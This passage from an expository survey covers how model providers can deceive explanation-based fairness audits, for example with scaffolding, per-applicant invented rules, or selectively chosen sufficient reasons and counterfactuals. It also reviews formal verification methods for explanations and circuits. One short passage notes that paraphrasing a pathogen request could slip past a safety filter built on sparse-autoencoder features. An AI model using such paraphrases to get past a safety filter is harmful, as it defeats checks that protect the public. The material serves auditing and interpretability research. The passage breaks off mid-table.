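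Milder discrimination is easier to hide. Suppose the two species are equally common, and the bank lends to everyone with a high salary, nobody with a low salary, and only elves in the middle band. The tree won't split on species first if at most half of applicants are in the middle band, apart from edge cases where one of the other bands is empty. At that limit, with a quarter of applicants in each of the other bands, the bank approves 75% of elves and 25% of ogres.

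Anyone who compares approval rates would notice a gap that large or a total ban on ogres, as Wilhelm and Zweig acknowledge for the ban. The results also assume very simple models with independent features, whereas real salaries may well differ between groups. Still, they are evidence against judging a feature's importance by how high it appears in a tree, because a tree has to put one feature first even when two matter equally, as salary and species do in the bank's rule.

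### A different rule for each applicant

In the cases so far, the provider has had to publish one surrogate for many people. But providers often explain each decision separately, over the internet, to someone who sees nothing else. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares this to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour and hides it by inventing a reason they are likely to accept.

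The provider makes its discriminatory decision about an applicant. It then constructs a new model that ignores the protected features but reaches the same decision for that applicant, and explains the new model instead of the real one. Such a model is easy to find, because half of all possible yes-or-no models that ignore the protected features give the required answer for any one person. If the real model is a decision tree, the provider can delete each question about a protected feature and keep the branch the applicant would have taken.

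Suppose a bank approves people under 60 if they earn more than $20,000, and older people only if they earn more than $50,000. The bank tells a 65-year-old earning $40,000 that it refuses applicants who don't earn more than $50,000. It tells a 45-year-old with the same income that it approves anyone who earns more than $20,000. Each rule fits the applicant's record and the decision, but neither mentions age. Le Merrer and Trédan proved that no test can detect this kind of deception from a single explanation.

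Together, though, the two applicants can expose it. They form an incoherent pair, meaning two inputs with the same permitted features but different decisions. A model has such a pair if and only if its decisions depend on a protected feature, so finding one proves that dependence, whatever the explanations were.

Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German loan data to see how hard the search is. They treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign nationality as protected, replaced these features in one applicant's record with those of another real applicant, and checked whether the decision changed.

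| Features replaced | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| All four | 4.25% |
| Foreign nationality | 2.27% |
| Employment | 1.86% |
| Age | 1.40% |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% |

When one protected feature at a time was set to a random value, even an unrealistic one, 8.09% of decisions changed, but a provider might recognise such records as tests.

At a rate of 4.25%, a tester needs about 106 independent attempts for a 99% chance of finding a pair. Replacing only sex and marital status, it takes about 1,700. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555, which correspond to a 99.9% chance.) Nobody had built these networks to discriminate, and stronger discrimination is easier to find. Let $p$ be the approval rate of the favoured group and $\alpha$ the other group's rate as a fraction of it, among people who match on the permitted features. If belonging to the favoured group never hurts an applicant,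 then

$$P(\text{incoherent pair}) = p(1-\alpha)$$

US employment guidelines use $\alpha = 0.8$ as a warning level. If $p$ is 50%, a model at that level gives incoherent answers to 10% of test pairs, so 44 attempts give a 99% chance of finding at least one such pair.

Le Merrer and Trédan think an isolated user can't practically detect the attack, which seems right. A rejected applicant can't easily apply 44 times under different identities, and the provider can limit the number of queries. A regulator that is allowed to submit test applications could probably manage that many, provided it knows which features the model uses. Even then, a failed search doesn't prove that no pair exists.

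FRAUD-Detect can't detect this deception because each explanation agrees with the decision it accompanies, so the error rates are zero in both groups. The deception requires switching to a new model for every applicant, so a provider that had committed to one model in advance couldn't carry it out.

### Anchors: rules from sampling

An auditor who can query the model doesn't have to accept the provider's rules and can generate others independently. The best-known method for this is Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) introduced in a paper of the same name. It looks for a rule $A$ that holds for the person in question and almost guarantees the model's decision:

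$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\cdot|A)}\big[\mathbb{1}[f(z) = f(x)]\big] \ge \tau$$

Here $D(\cdot|A)$ is a distribution of altered records that all satisfy the rule, and $\tau$ is usually 0.95. The left-hand side is the rule's precision. Nobody can calculate it exactly for an arbitrary model, so Anchors estimates it by running the model on samples. In its simplest form, the method starts with an empty rule, tries adding each possible condition, and keeps the one that gives the highest estimated precision. It repeats this until the samples show with high confidence that the rule's precision is at least $\tau$. Shorter rules are better because they usually cover more people.

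If nobody has tampered with the model, this method can reveal discrimination. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be arrested again. One rule predicted re-arrest for unmarried black men who had one to five prior offences and whose crime was not against property. They concluded that the model would be unfair if used for bail decisions.

Anchors shares a weakness with LIME and SHAP because it also relies on the model's outputs for artificial inputs. For tabular data, it keeps the features named in the rule and fills in the rest from elsewhere in the data, which can produce unlikely combinations. For images, it pastes another picture over the parts outside the rule, and *GANchors* (2019) found that the results don't resemble the model's training data. A scaffolded model, which behaves harmlessly on off-manifold inputs, might therefore fool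 Anchors too. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* assumes an attacker who doesn't know which method the auditor will use and exploits weaknesses that perturbation-based methods share.

No published attack appears to target Anchors. Slack and colleagues tested their scaffolding attack only on LIME and SHAP, and an attack built for one method may fail against another, so the resistance of Anchors is untested.

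The rules can mislead without an attack, because the precision threshold allows exceptions. Suppose Anchors returns the rule "income above $50,000, so approve", and 4% of the sampled records belong to a minority. If the model refused them all and approved everybody else, the rule would still have a precision of 96%. An auditor who read it as a guarantee would wrongly conclude that group membership makes no difference to people with that income.

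*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) translated models into logical formulas and used an automated solver to search for inputs that satisfy a rule but receive a different decision from the one the rule gives. Most rules had such counterexamples somewhere in the input space. That is a harsh standard for a method that describes the model's behaviour only around one case, and many of the counterexamples could never occur. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) therefore repeated the check using background knowledge to exclude impossible inputs. Across three types of model, the average share of Anchors' rules that were correct rose from 7–24% to 70–74%, which still left more than a quarter with counterexamples.

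## What a formal explanation guarantees

A formal explanation is a claim that certain feature values determine the model's decision, and a verifier proves it for every input in a stated region. Anchors produces the same kind of claim but tests it on only a sample of inputs, so many of the rules it produced had counterexamples.

### Sufficient reasons

Let $x$ be an applicant and $S$ a set of features. The set is sufficient for the decision $f(x)$ if every possible input that matches the applicant on $S$ gets the same decision:

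$$\forall z:\ \big(z_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \Rightarrow f(z) = f(x)$$

The set of all features trivially meets this condition, because only the applicant's own record matches on every feature. A sufficient reason must therefore also be minimal, meaning that if any one of its features is removed, the rest no longer guarantee the decision.

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, give the example of a college that looks at four yes-or-no features: whether the applicant passed the entrance exam ($E$), is applying for the first time ($F$), has a high grade average ($G$) and has work experience ($W$). It admits anyone who satisfies

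$$E \wedge (\neg F \vee G \vee W)$$

In words, applicants must pass the exam, and they must also have applied before, have high grades or have work experience.

Greg, written $(E, \neg F, \neg G, W)$, passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. His admission has two sufficient reasons. One is that he passed the exam and has applied before, and the other is that he passed the exam and has work experience. The second is sufficient because the college admits all four kinds of applicant who share Greg's exam result and work experience, one for each combination of $F$ and $G$.

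The complete reason for a decision joins all its sufficient reasons with "or". For Greg, this is $E \wedge (\neg F \vee W)$. His exam result appears in both sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Hirth proved that changing only a value that appears in every sufficient reason always reverses the decision.

If a sufficient reason leaves out a feature, changing only that feature cannot change the applicant's decision. An auditor wants to establish this about sex, but the proof covers only one applicant at a time. Neither of Greg's reasons includes grades, yet the college uses them. Susan, a first-time applicant who passed the exam and has no work experience, gets in only because her grades are high.

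### The deletion algorithm

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, describe a simple way to compute a sufficient reason. It works for any model that has a translation into logical or arithmetic constraints. The algorithm starts with every feature fixed at the applicant's value and goes through the features one at a time:

1. Free the feature, so that it can take any value.
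2. Ask the verifier for a counterexample, an input that matches the applicant on all the features still fixed but gets a different decision.
3. If a counterexample exists, fix the feature again. If the verifier proves that none exists, leave the feature free.

For Greg, in the order $E$, $F$, $G$, $W$, the run looks like this:

| Feature freed | Values still fixed | Counterexample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
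| $E$ | $\neg F, \neg G, W$ | Someone like Greg who failed the exam | Fix $E$ again |
| $F$ | $E, \neg G, W$ | None | Leave $F$ free |
| $G$ | $E, W$ | None | Leave $G$ free |
| $W$ | $E$ | A first-time applicant who passed the exam but has neither high grades nor work experience | Fix $W$ again |

The result is $\{E, W\}$. One query per feature is enough because freeing more features later only adds inputs to the region, so a counterexample that forced the algorithm to keep a feature remains one.

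If the algorithm had tested $W$ before $F$, it would have returned $\{E, \neg F\}$, so whoever sets the testing order can influence which true reason it returns.

### Minimal and minimum reasons

A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any of its features would make it insufficient. It is minimum if no other sufficient reason for that decision has fewer features. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a high income, and also to anyone who owns a home and has no debts. An applicant who meets all three conditions has two minimal reasons, {high income} and {home, no debts}, but only the first is minimum. If the deletion algorithm frees income first, it returns the longer reason.

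Ignatiev and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding a minimum reason. For each counterexample, a reason must fix at least one of the features that differ from the original case. In the bank example, the algorithm first tries the empty set, and the verifier returns someone with a low income, no home and debts. The reason must therefore contain at least one of these three features. Suppose the algorithm tries {home} next. The verifier returns a homeowner with a low income and debts, so the reason must contain income or debts. The set {high income} meets both requirements, and the verifier finds no counterexample to it. No smaller set meets them, so this reason is minimum.

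In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, and even a single query about a neural network can be very slow. Most tools therefore compute only minimal reasons.

### Reasons that hold only near the input

For neural networks, researchers usually prove something weaker. They let the free features move only a distance $\epsilon$ from their original values:

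$$\forall z:\ \big(\|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ and }\ z_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \Rightarrow f(z) = f(x)$$

The first condition keeps every feature within $\epsilon$ of its original value. This suits images, where people often want to know whether slight changes to some pixels could alter the label. If no change within the region alters the label, the empty set is a sufficient reason.

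Such a reason can mislead an auditor who takes it for a statement about all inputs. Suppose a loan model records sex as 0 or 1 and the proof uses $\epsilon = 0.05$. For an applicant recorded as 0, the proof covers values only up to 0.05, so it excludes 1. A valid reason can then omit sex even if changing the entry to 1 would reverse the decision.

The solution is to let sex take both values while the other features stay within $\epsilon$. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) explains how its method can handle features with a few separate values this way. An auditor therefore needs to see the region as well as the list of features.

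### Why attacks on sampling fail here

The scores from LIME and SHAP depend on the model and on the artificial inputs that the method generates. A decision's sufficient reasons depend only on $f$, the input $x$ and the region. Two models that agree everywhere in the region have the same sufficient reasons, so changing the set of true reasons requires changing the function in the region.

The scaffolding attack relies on a detector that recognises the explanation method's queries, but a verifier analyses the whole program, including the detector, without sending queries. If a defendant's record would still look real with a different race entered, the scaffolded model gives the altered record the opposite decision. The altered record is then a counterexample to any set of features that leaves out race, so every sufficient reason for this defendant's decision must include race.

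A proof also exposes the invented rules from the bouncer problem. The bank in that example set a higher income threshold for older people, but told a 65-year-old earning $40,000 that it refused the loan because of income. A 45-year-old with the same income gets the loan, so income alone is not a sufficient reason for the refusal. The only sufficient reason includes both age and income.

These guarantees hold only if the proof is about the model that makes the decisions and the verifier has no errors. They also don't prevent the provider from changing the model. Because the region usually includes off-manifold inputs, the provider can sometimes change the reasons without changing the decision for any real applicant, and the new reasons will still be true of the new model.

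### How far the method scales

Additive models are among the easiest neural networks to explain formally. They give each feature its own small network and add up the results:

$$\text{score}(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

Suppose an applicant's score is 10 and the bank approves any score of at least 0. Within the region, changes to five features could lower the score by at most 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 points. Freeing the first three could lower the score by 6, so the approval is safe, but freeing a fourth could lower it by 13. The minimum reason therefore consists of the last two features. If the deletion algorithm had started with the 8-point feature and then tried the rest in ascending order, it would have freed only one more and returned a three-feature reason.

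*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm built on this idea. The verifier examines the small networks in parallel and narrows down each feature's largest possible effect until it can rank the features. A binary search then finds how many features the algorithm can free. The researchers compared this method with the deletion algorithm on three tabular datasets. For the results below, the deletion algorithm ordered features by the model's sensitivity to them.

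| Dataset | Features in minimum reason | Time | Features in reason found by deletion | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 | 36 s | 16.3 | 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 | 133 s | 3.8 | 408 s |
| FICO HELOC (home-equity credit) | 5.6 | 318 s | 9.5 | 250 s |

The new algorithm was faster on two datasets and slower on the third. The explanations it produces are short enough for a loan officer to read, but they hold only for inputs within $\epsilon$ of the applicant's record.

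Bassan and colleagues also tried replacing each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took only five to seven seconds and gave shorter explanations, with about three features on average. But when they checked these explanations with a verifier, only 31% were sufficient on the Credit data and 25% on HELOC. Although nobody had tried to fool the sampling, it missed narrow peaks and dips in the small networks and so left out features that mattered.

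Ordinary neural networks are harder because the features interact. FAME, the method by Boumazouza and colleagues, saves time by freeing many pixels at once. Testing each pixel separately and then freeing all those that passed would be unsafe, because changes that don't affect the decision individually can affect it together. Greg, for example, would still get in if only his application history or only his work experience changed, but not if both did.

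FAME therefore uses an approximate verifier that replaces the network with a simple linear bound. For each rival class $i$, the bound limits how far that class's score could rise above the predicted class's score. The pixels' worst-case effects $c_{ij}$ on this bound add up, much as in an additive model, so FAME can free a set $A$ of pixels if

$$\bar{b}_i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{ij} \le 0 \quad \text{for every rival class } i$$

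Here $\bar{b}_i$ is the bound's value at the original image, which is negative if the predicted class is safely ahead. After freeing one batch, FAME recomputes the bound for a smaller region in which only a limited number of further pixels can change together. This tightens the bound, so more pixels may qualify.

Every pixel that FAME frees is irrelevant within the region. But the bound overestimates what the network could do, so FAME may keep unnecessary pixels. The researchers compared FAME with VERIX+, a leading tool that uses an exact verifier, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB).

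| Network | VERIX+: features in explanation | Time | FAME: features in explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 s | 225 | 8.8 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 s | 122 | 5.6 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 s | 333 | 5.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 s | 322 | 7.4 s |

FAME was faster than VERIX+ on all four networks and gave smaller explanations on three. Its explanations can be smaller even though VERIX+ explanations are minimal, because a minimal explanation isn't necessarily the smallest possible.

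The largest test used a ResNet, an image network with shortcut connections between layers, trained on the CIFAR-10 photos. The network had only two residual blocks, but VERIX+ consistently ran out of time or memory on it. On average, a single round of FAME freed 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 and took about 32 minutes on a data-centre GPU. The paper reports a lower figure, 241, for the full procedure and doesn't explain the drop.

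Either way, the explanation contains more than half the image and holds only if each colour value changes by at most 2 steps on a scale of 255. The proof is sound, but a person can't learn much about why the network chose its label from a list of at least 548 pixels.

### Circuits that provably match the model

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network through its internal components instead of its input features. A circuit is a subset of components, such as neurons or image filters, that supposedly accounts for some behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers patch all the other components, which means setting them to fixed values, often zero or their average, and check whether the output stays about the same. The usual tests try only a sample of inputs, so they have the same weakness as sampled explanations.

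Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the sample with a proof. Let $f_C$ be the network with everything outside the circuit $C$ set to fixed values. The circuit has to match the full network to within a tolerance $\delta$ throughout a region $Z$:

$$\forall z \in Z:\ \|f_C(z) - f(z)\| \le \delta$$

In their experiments, $Z$ consists of small neighbourhoods around a batch of images. They combine the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, so that a standard verifier can bound the difference between the two outputs. They then apply the deletion algorithm to components, removing each one if the verifier can still prove the match without it.

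| Dataset | Components in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that matched throughout the region | Components in proved circuit | Time for proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

Finding a circuit by sampling took less than half a second. The proved circuits were only slightly larger, but they matched the network throughout the region in every case.

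The choice of fixed values is somewhat arbitrary, so a second theorem guarantees that the circuit still matches the network on particular images when the other components take any values that inputs in the region could produce. Only 33 to 63% of the circuits found by setting components to zero or to their average met this standard, depending on the dataset and the method.

Deletion also gives a weaker guarantee for circuits than for sufficient reasons. Adding a feature to a sufficient set never stops it from being sufficient, but adding a component to a circuit can stop its output from matching the network's. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ that outputs $x_2$. It combines its components with XOR, which returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. One circuit has three components, whose values are $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel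 out, so the circuit correctly outputs $x_2$. Removing any single component breaks the circuit, which makes it look minimal, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves a smaller circuit that works. The researchers proved that this problem disappears if the circuit has to satisfy both theorems and the patching region meets certain conditions.

Neither theorem applies outside the chosen region, so whoever picks the images also decides where the proof holds. A match within $\delta$ does not always mean the same decision, since two classes may have nearly equal scores. The proof also does not establish what the components represent.

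### Circuits that provably stay the same

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) addresses a different problem. Researchers find a circuit for a concept such as "crocodile" by running a search algorithm on a set of example images, and replacing a few of the images can produce a different circuit. The paper's method runs the search 1,000 times, and in each run every image has, say, a 60% chance of being deleted. The method keeps a component only if, after allowing for statistical error, the algorithm would select it in more than 95% of such runs.

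With 99.9% confidence, the theorem guarantees that the decision to include a component would stay the same after up to $r$ edits to the set of examples. An edit adds, removes or replaces one image. If $q$ is the probability of deleting an image and $\tau$ is the required share of runs, then $r$ is the largest whole number that satisfies

$$q^r \ge 1.5 - \tau$$

With the standard settings for images, $q = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the right-hand side is 0.55. Since $0.6$ is above 0.55 and $0.6^2 = 0.36$ is below it, the guarantee covers one edit. Larger example sets allow the guarantee to cover more edits, up to 59 in one test.

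The method works on larger networks than Hadad and colleagues could handle, including the language model GPT-2 Small, because it doesn't have to verify the network. But its theorem doesn't guarantee that the circuit behaves like the model, and the experiments suggest that it often doesn't. On ordinary ImageNet photos, the circuits recognised 95% of images of their own class, compared with 78% for the full network. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photos, the figures were 94% and 7%, so the circuits and the network must have disagreed on at least 87% of the images.

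Anani and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign that the circuits capture the concept, but it is a reason for caution for an auditor who wants to know how the model makes its decisions. The accuracy test also uses only images of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that always predicted "crocodile" would score perfectly on crocodiles.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a similar point about language models. Researchers often interpret these models with replacement networks, such as sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a short list of labelled features. A replacement network that always showed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable and completely uninformative. Ladner and Althoff therefore first prove a limit on how far the replacement's output can depart from the original's. For a sparse autoencoder,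 the condition is

$$\forall h \in H_k:\ \|h - \text{SAE}_k(h)\|_\infty \le \delta$$

where $H_k$ is a region of possible activity at layer $k$, built from paraphrases of a sentence.

In GPT-2, the departures were substantial and grew in later layers. Using the verifier while retraining one autoencoder cut the proved limit by about 90%. Even so, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would stay among the strongest under paraphrase. This may be partly due to the language model itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time.

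In an example from the same paper, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features related to pathogens, but after a paraphrase the strongest features relate to workplace culture. A safety filter that relied on these features would block the original request but allow the paraphrase.

Each proof covers one layer. Ladner and Althoff construct the region separately at each layer because current verifiers can't follow a whole set of paraphrases through the full model.

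### Compact proofs of performance

A proof can also measure how good an explanation is. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation of a model's workings to prove a lower bound $b$ on its average performance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\text{score}(l, f(t))\big] \ge b$$

Here $t$ is an input, $l$ is the correct answer and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs. In this study, the score was accuracy.

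The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which averages 99.92% across the models, but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations.

The researchers then worked out how the models do the task. The attention mechanism gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number with the most weight, while the order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof that uses part of this explanation needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. It takes about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and still guarantees 95.3% accuracy. Proofs that rely more on the explanation need about $2^{21}$ operations, but the best of them guarantees only 70%.

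The guarantees weaken because the explanation leaves out some of what the model does, and a valid proof must assume worst-case values for the unexplained parts. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test of an explanation's accuracy, which tightens the bound, and its simplicity, which shortens the proof.

This is useful when the provider has an interest in the result. If a provider gives a false explanation of how its model works, the calculation still produces a true bound, though a weaker one. The provider can't use a false explanation to prove that the model performs better than it does.

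But the theorem is about an average, so a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy still allows errors on every member of a group that makes up 4% of the inputs. An accuracy guarantee also doesn't show whether the decisions depend on a protected feature, although the formula allows other scores.

Gross and colleagues had to design their proofs by hand for a one-layer model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the process with a crosscoder, which describes the activity of many layers with one shared set of features. The proof tracks the gap between the real activity and the crosscoder's description from layer to layer:

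$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \text{error added at layer } l$$

The constant $K_l$ limits how much layer $l$ can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer could triple the difference and add an error of 0.1, a difference that started at zero could exceed 2,900 after ten layers. In tests on a language model with 33 million parameters, the bounds were informative within a single layer of one type, but they were too loose to guarantee anything for the full model.

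## Choosing which true explanation to show

A decision can have many sufficient reasons, and a proof that one of them is valid doesn't settle which one the auditor sees. Greg's admission to the college had two. The deletion algorithm, which frees one feature at a time, tested his features in the order $E$, $F$, $G$, $W$ and returned his exam result and work experience, $\{E, W\}$. If the provider moves work experience to the front, the run changes:

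| Feature freed | Values still fixed | Counterexample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W$ | $E, \neg F, \neg G$ | None | Leave $W$ free |
| $E$ | $\neg F, \neg G$ | Someone with these values who failed the exam | Fix $E$ again |
| $F$ | $E, \neg G$ | A first-time applicant who passed the exam but has neither high grades nor work experience | Fix $F$ again |
| $G$ | $E, \neg F$ | None | Leave $G$ free |

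The result is now $\{E, \neg F\}$, which omits work experience. The provider can hide any feature this way, as long as at least one sufficient reason omits it. The provider can also test all the protected features first. If some sufficient reason contains none of them, the algorithm will free them all, because the values that remain fixed include that whole reason.

Real models can offer far more choice. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, counted 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons for a decision tree's classification of one image of a handwritten digit, and some of those reasons had few pixels in common. The paper also gives a bound by which even a shallow tree, one that tests at most six of its 63 yes-or-no features in each case, can have more than 430,000 sufficient reasons for a single decision. A regulator could require a minimum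 reason, one with the fewest features, but there can be exponentially many of those too.

### When selection can hide bias

Darwiche and Hirth worked out when this freedom lets a provider hide discrimination. They call a decision biased if changing only the applicant's protected features could reverse it. A classifier is biased if it would make a biased decision about at least one possible applicant.

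Their Theorem 4 is that a decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose one of the reasons contains no protected feature. Changing only protected features leaves every value in that reason as it was, so the decision stays the same and is not biased.
2. Now suppose the decision is not biased. The applicant's unprotected features then guarantee it, whatever the protected ones are. Removing the unprotected features that aren't needed leaves a sufficient reason with no protected feature in it.

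Theorem 5 is that a classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason containing a protected feature:

1. If the classifier is biased, it makes a biased decision about someone. By Theorem 4, every reason for that decision contains a protected feature.
2. Conversely, take any sufficient reason that contains protected features. Because the reason is minimal, its other values don't guarantee the decision without them. Some applicant therefore matches those other values but gets the opposite decision.
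3. Change that applicant's protected features to the values in the reason. The applicant now matches the whole reason, so the decision flips. Only protected features have changed, so the classifier is biased.

Darwiche and Hirth illustrate the theorems with a college that admits people with good grades ($G$) if they also passed the exam ($E$), are male ($M$) or come from a rich hometown ($R$):

$$(G \wedge E) \vee (G \wedge M) \vee (G \wedge R)$$

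Sex and hometown are protected.

| Applicant | Features | Decision | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | $G, \neg E, M, R$ | Admit | $\{G, M\}$ and $\{G, R\}$ |
| Lisa | $G, E, \neg M, R$ | Admit | $\{G, E\}$ and $\{G, R\}$ |
| Heather | $G, \neg E, \neg M, R$ | Admit | $\{G, R\}$ |
| Nancy | $G, \neg E, \neg M, \neg R$ | Refuse | $\{\neg E, \neg M, \neg R\}$ |

Both of Bob's reasons contain a protected feature, so the college can't hide the bias in his case by choosing between them. It can still choose which protected feature to reveal. If the auditor is only looking for sex discrimination, the college can show $\{G, R\}$.

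Lisa's admission has two reasons, and the college can choose which to show. $\{G, E\}$ is true, and a verifier would confirm it. Her admission isn't biased, since her grades and exam result guarantee it. But an auditor who concludes that hometown never matters would be wrong, because Heather and Nancy differ only in hometown and get different decisions. The other reason, $\{G, R\}$, would have proved by Theorem 5 that the classifier is biased. By showing $\{G, E\}$ instead, the college can use a true statement to game a check that no protected feature appears in the explanation.

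The college can't do this for everyone. Four of the 16 possible kinds of applicant have good grades but failed the exam. The decisions about those four are all biased, so any reason the college gives them will contain a protected feature. To keep the bias hidden, the college also has to control which cases the auditor sees or get lucky with the sample. These guarantees cover only the features on the protected list, so a proxy for one of them counts as a permitted feature.

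### The complete reason

The obvious remedy is to require the complete reason, which joins all the sufficient reasons with "or", so the provider cannot choose among them. Bob's complete reason is $G \wedge (M \vee R)$ and Lisa's is $G \wedge (E \vee R)$.

An auditor can test a decision for bias without listing the separate reasons by replacing every unprotected value in the complete reason with "true". The decision is unbiased if the result is always true. Lisa's formula becomes $\text{true} \wedge (\text{true} \vee R)$, which is true whatever $R$ is. Bob's becomes $M \vee R$, which can be false, so the decision about him is biased.

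Lisa's complete reason also shows that the classifier depends on $R$, because it contains $R$ and changes if $R$ is set to false. But a classifier can depend on $R$ even when the complete reason for a particular decision doesn't contain it. For example, the college refuses a man with poor grades, and the complete reason for the refusal is just $\neg G$.

Darwiche and Hirth compute complete reasons from a decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a decision. Suppose a bank approves existing customers ($C$) if they have no debts ($N$), and new customers if they are men ($M$):

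$$(C \wedge N) \vee (\neg C \wedge M)$$

The applicant is a man with no debts who is an existing customer. The method has two steps:

1. At each question, add the case in which both answers lead to approval. The question here is whether the applicant is an existing customer. A man with no debts gets the loan either way, so the method adds $N \wedge M$.
2. Delete every case that requires a value the applicant doesn't have. This removes $\neg C \wedge M$.

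The result is $(C \wedge N) \vee (N \wedge M)$. Each step takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, no matter how many sufficient reasons the decision has. The test for a biased decision is equally fast.

Some older methods for listing sufficient reasons lack the first step. They look for a set of minimal conditions that together describe the classifier, and $C \wedge N$ and $\neg C \wedge M$ already do that for the bank. Such a method may never generate $N \wedge M$, and it would then report only $\{C, N\}$ for this applicant and miss the reason that mentions sex, even if the provider isn't trying to conceal it.

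Checking whether a protected feature appears in any reason can be harder than testing one decision for bias. Audemard and colleagues gave a fast method for decision trees. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) reports that the problem is NP-complete for a more general class of diagrams, which can test features in a different order on each branch. This means no known method solves it quickly in every case.

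An auditor who has the whole model as a formula can avoid that problem by looking for biased decisions directly. Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, give a formula that describes every biased approval at once. With one protected feature $M$, it is

$$f \wedge \neg\,(f_{M=1} \wedge f_{M=0})$$

where $f_{M=1}$ is the classifier with $M$ set to true. In words, these are the people whom the bank approves but would not approve under both values of $M$. For the bank, the formula reduces to $\neg C \wedge M$, meaning new customers who are men. A matching formula for refusals gives new customers who are women. The auditor no longer depends on the provider's choice of cases or reasons.

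### The cost of compiling a neural network

Decision trees are already in a convenient form. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) derives complete reasons for trees and diagrams with numeric features and more than two possible decisions. Explaining a neural network this way first requires compiling it into a suitable diagram or logical formula, and this step takes the most computation.

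Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, did this for networks whose inputs and neurons take only the values 0 and 1. They compile each neuron into a diagram, connect the diagrams in the same way as the neurons, and then compile the result into a form that allows fast queries. The diagram for a single neuron with $n$ inputs may need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ nodes, or about $10^{15}$ for 100 inputs. If the weights are whole numbers, about $nW$ nodes are enough, where $W$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. With 100 inputs and $W = 1{,}000$, that is about 100,000 nodes.

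Weights that aren't whole numbers can be scaled up and truncated, which increased the feasible size from dozens of features to hundreds. But the compiled version then describes the network with the altered weights, so an auditor would have to check that the provider uses that version to make decisions.

In *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, Darwiche (2020) described a compiled network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones in 16-by-16 images with 98.74% accuracy. One sufficient reason for a "zero" contained three of the 256 pixels. If those three are white, the network classifies the image as a zero whatever the other 253 contain. He considered compilers the main bottleneck for larger applications. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) still described the earlier methods as limited to small networks.

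### Cherry-picking counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would have reversed the decision, give the provider a similar choice. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical woman who is refused a loan. The provider tells her that she would have succeeded with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but leaves out that being male would also have been enough.

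Their definition starts from the provider's procedure, which consists of the models it considers, its methods for generating counterfactuals and its criterion for ranking them. The provider cherry-picks if it shows anything other than the top-ranked counterfactual. In the example, the provider had said it preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so it should have shown the one about being male.

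A provider can get around this by choosing the criterion after looking at the candidates. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance. In another of their examples, a 30-year-old woman earns €25,000 and has a temporary contract. Two of the five candidates are:

| Changes that would get her the loan | Number of changes | Distance from her record |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
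| Income of €26,000, permanent contract, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

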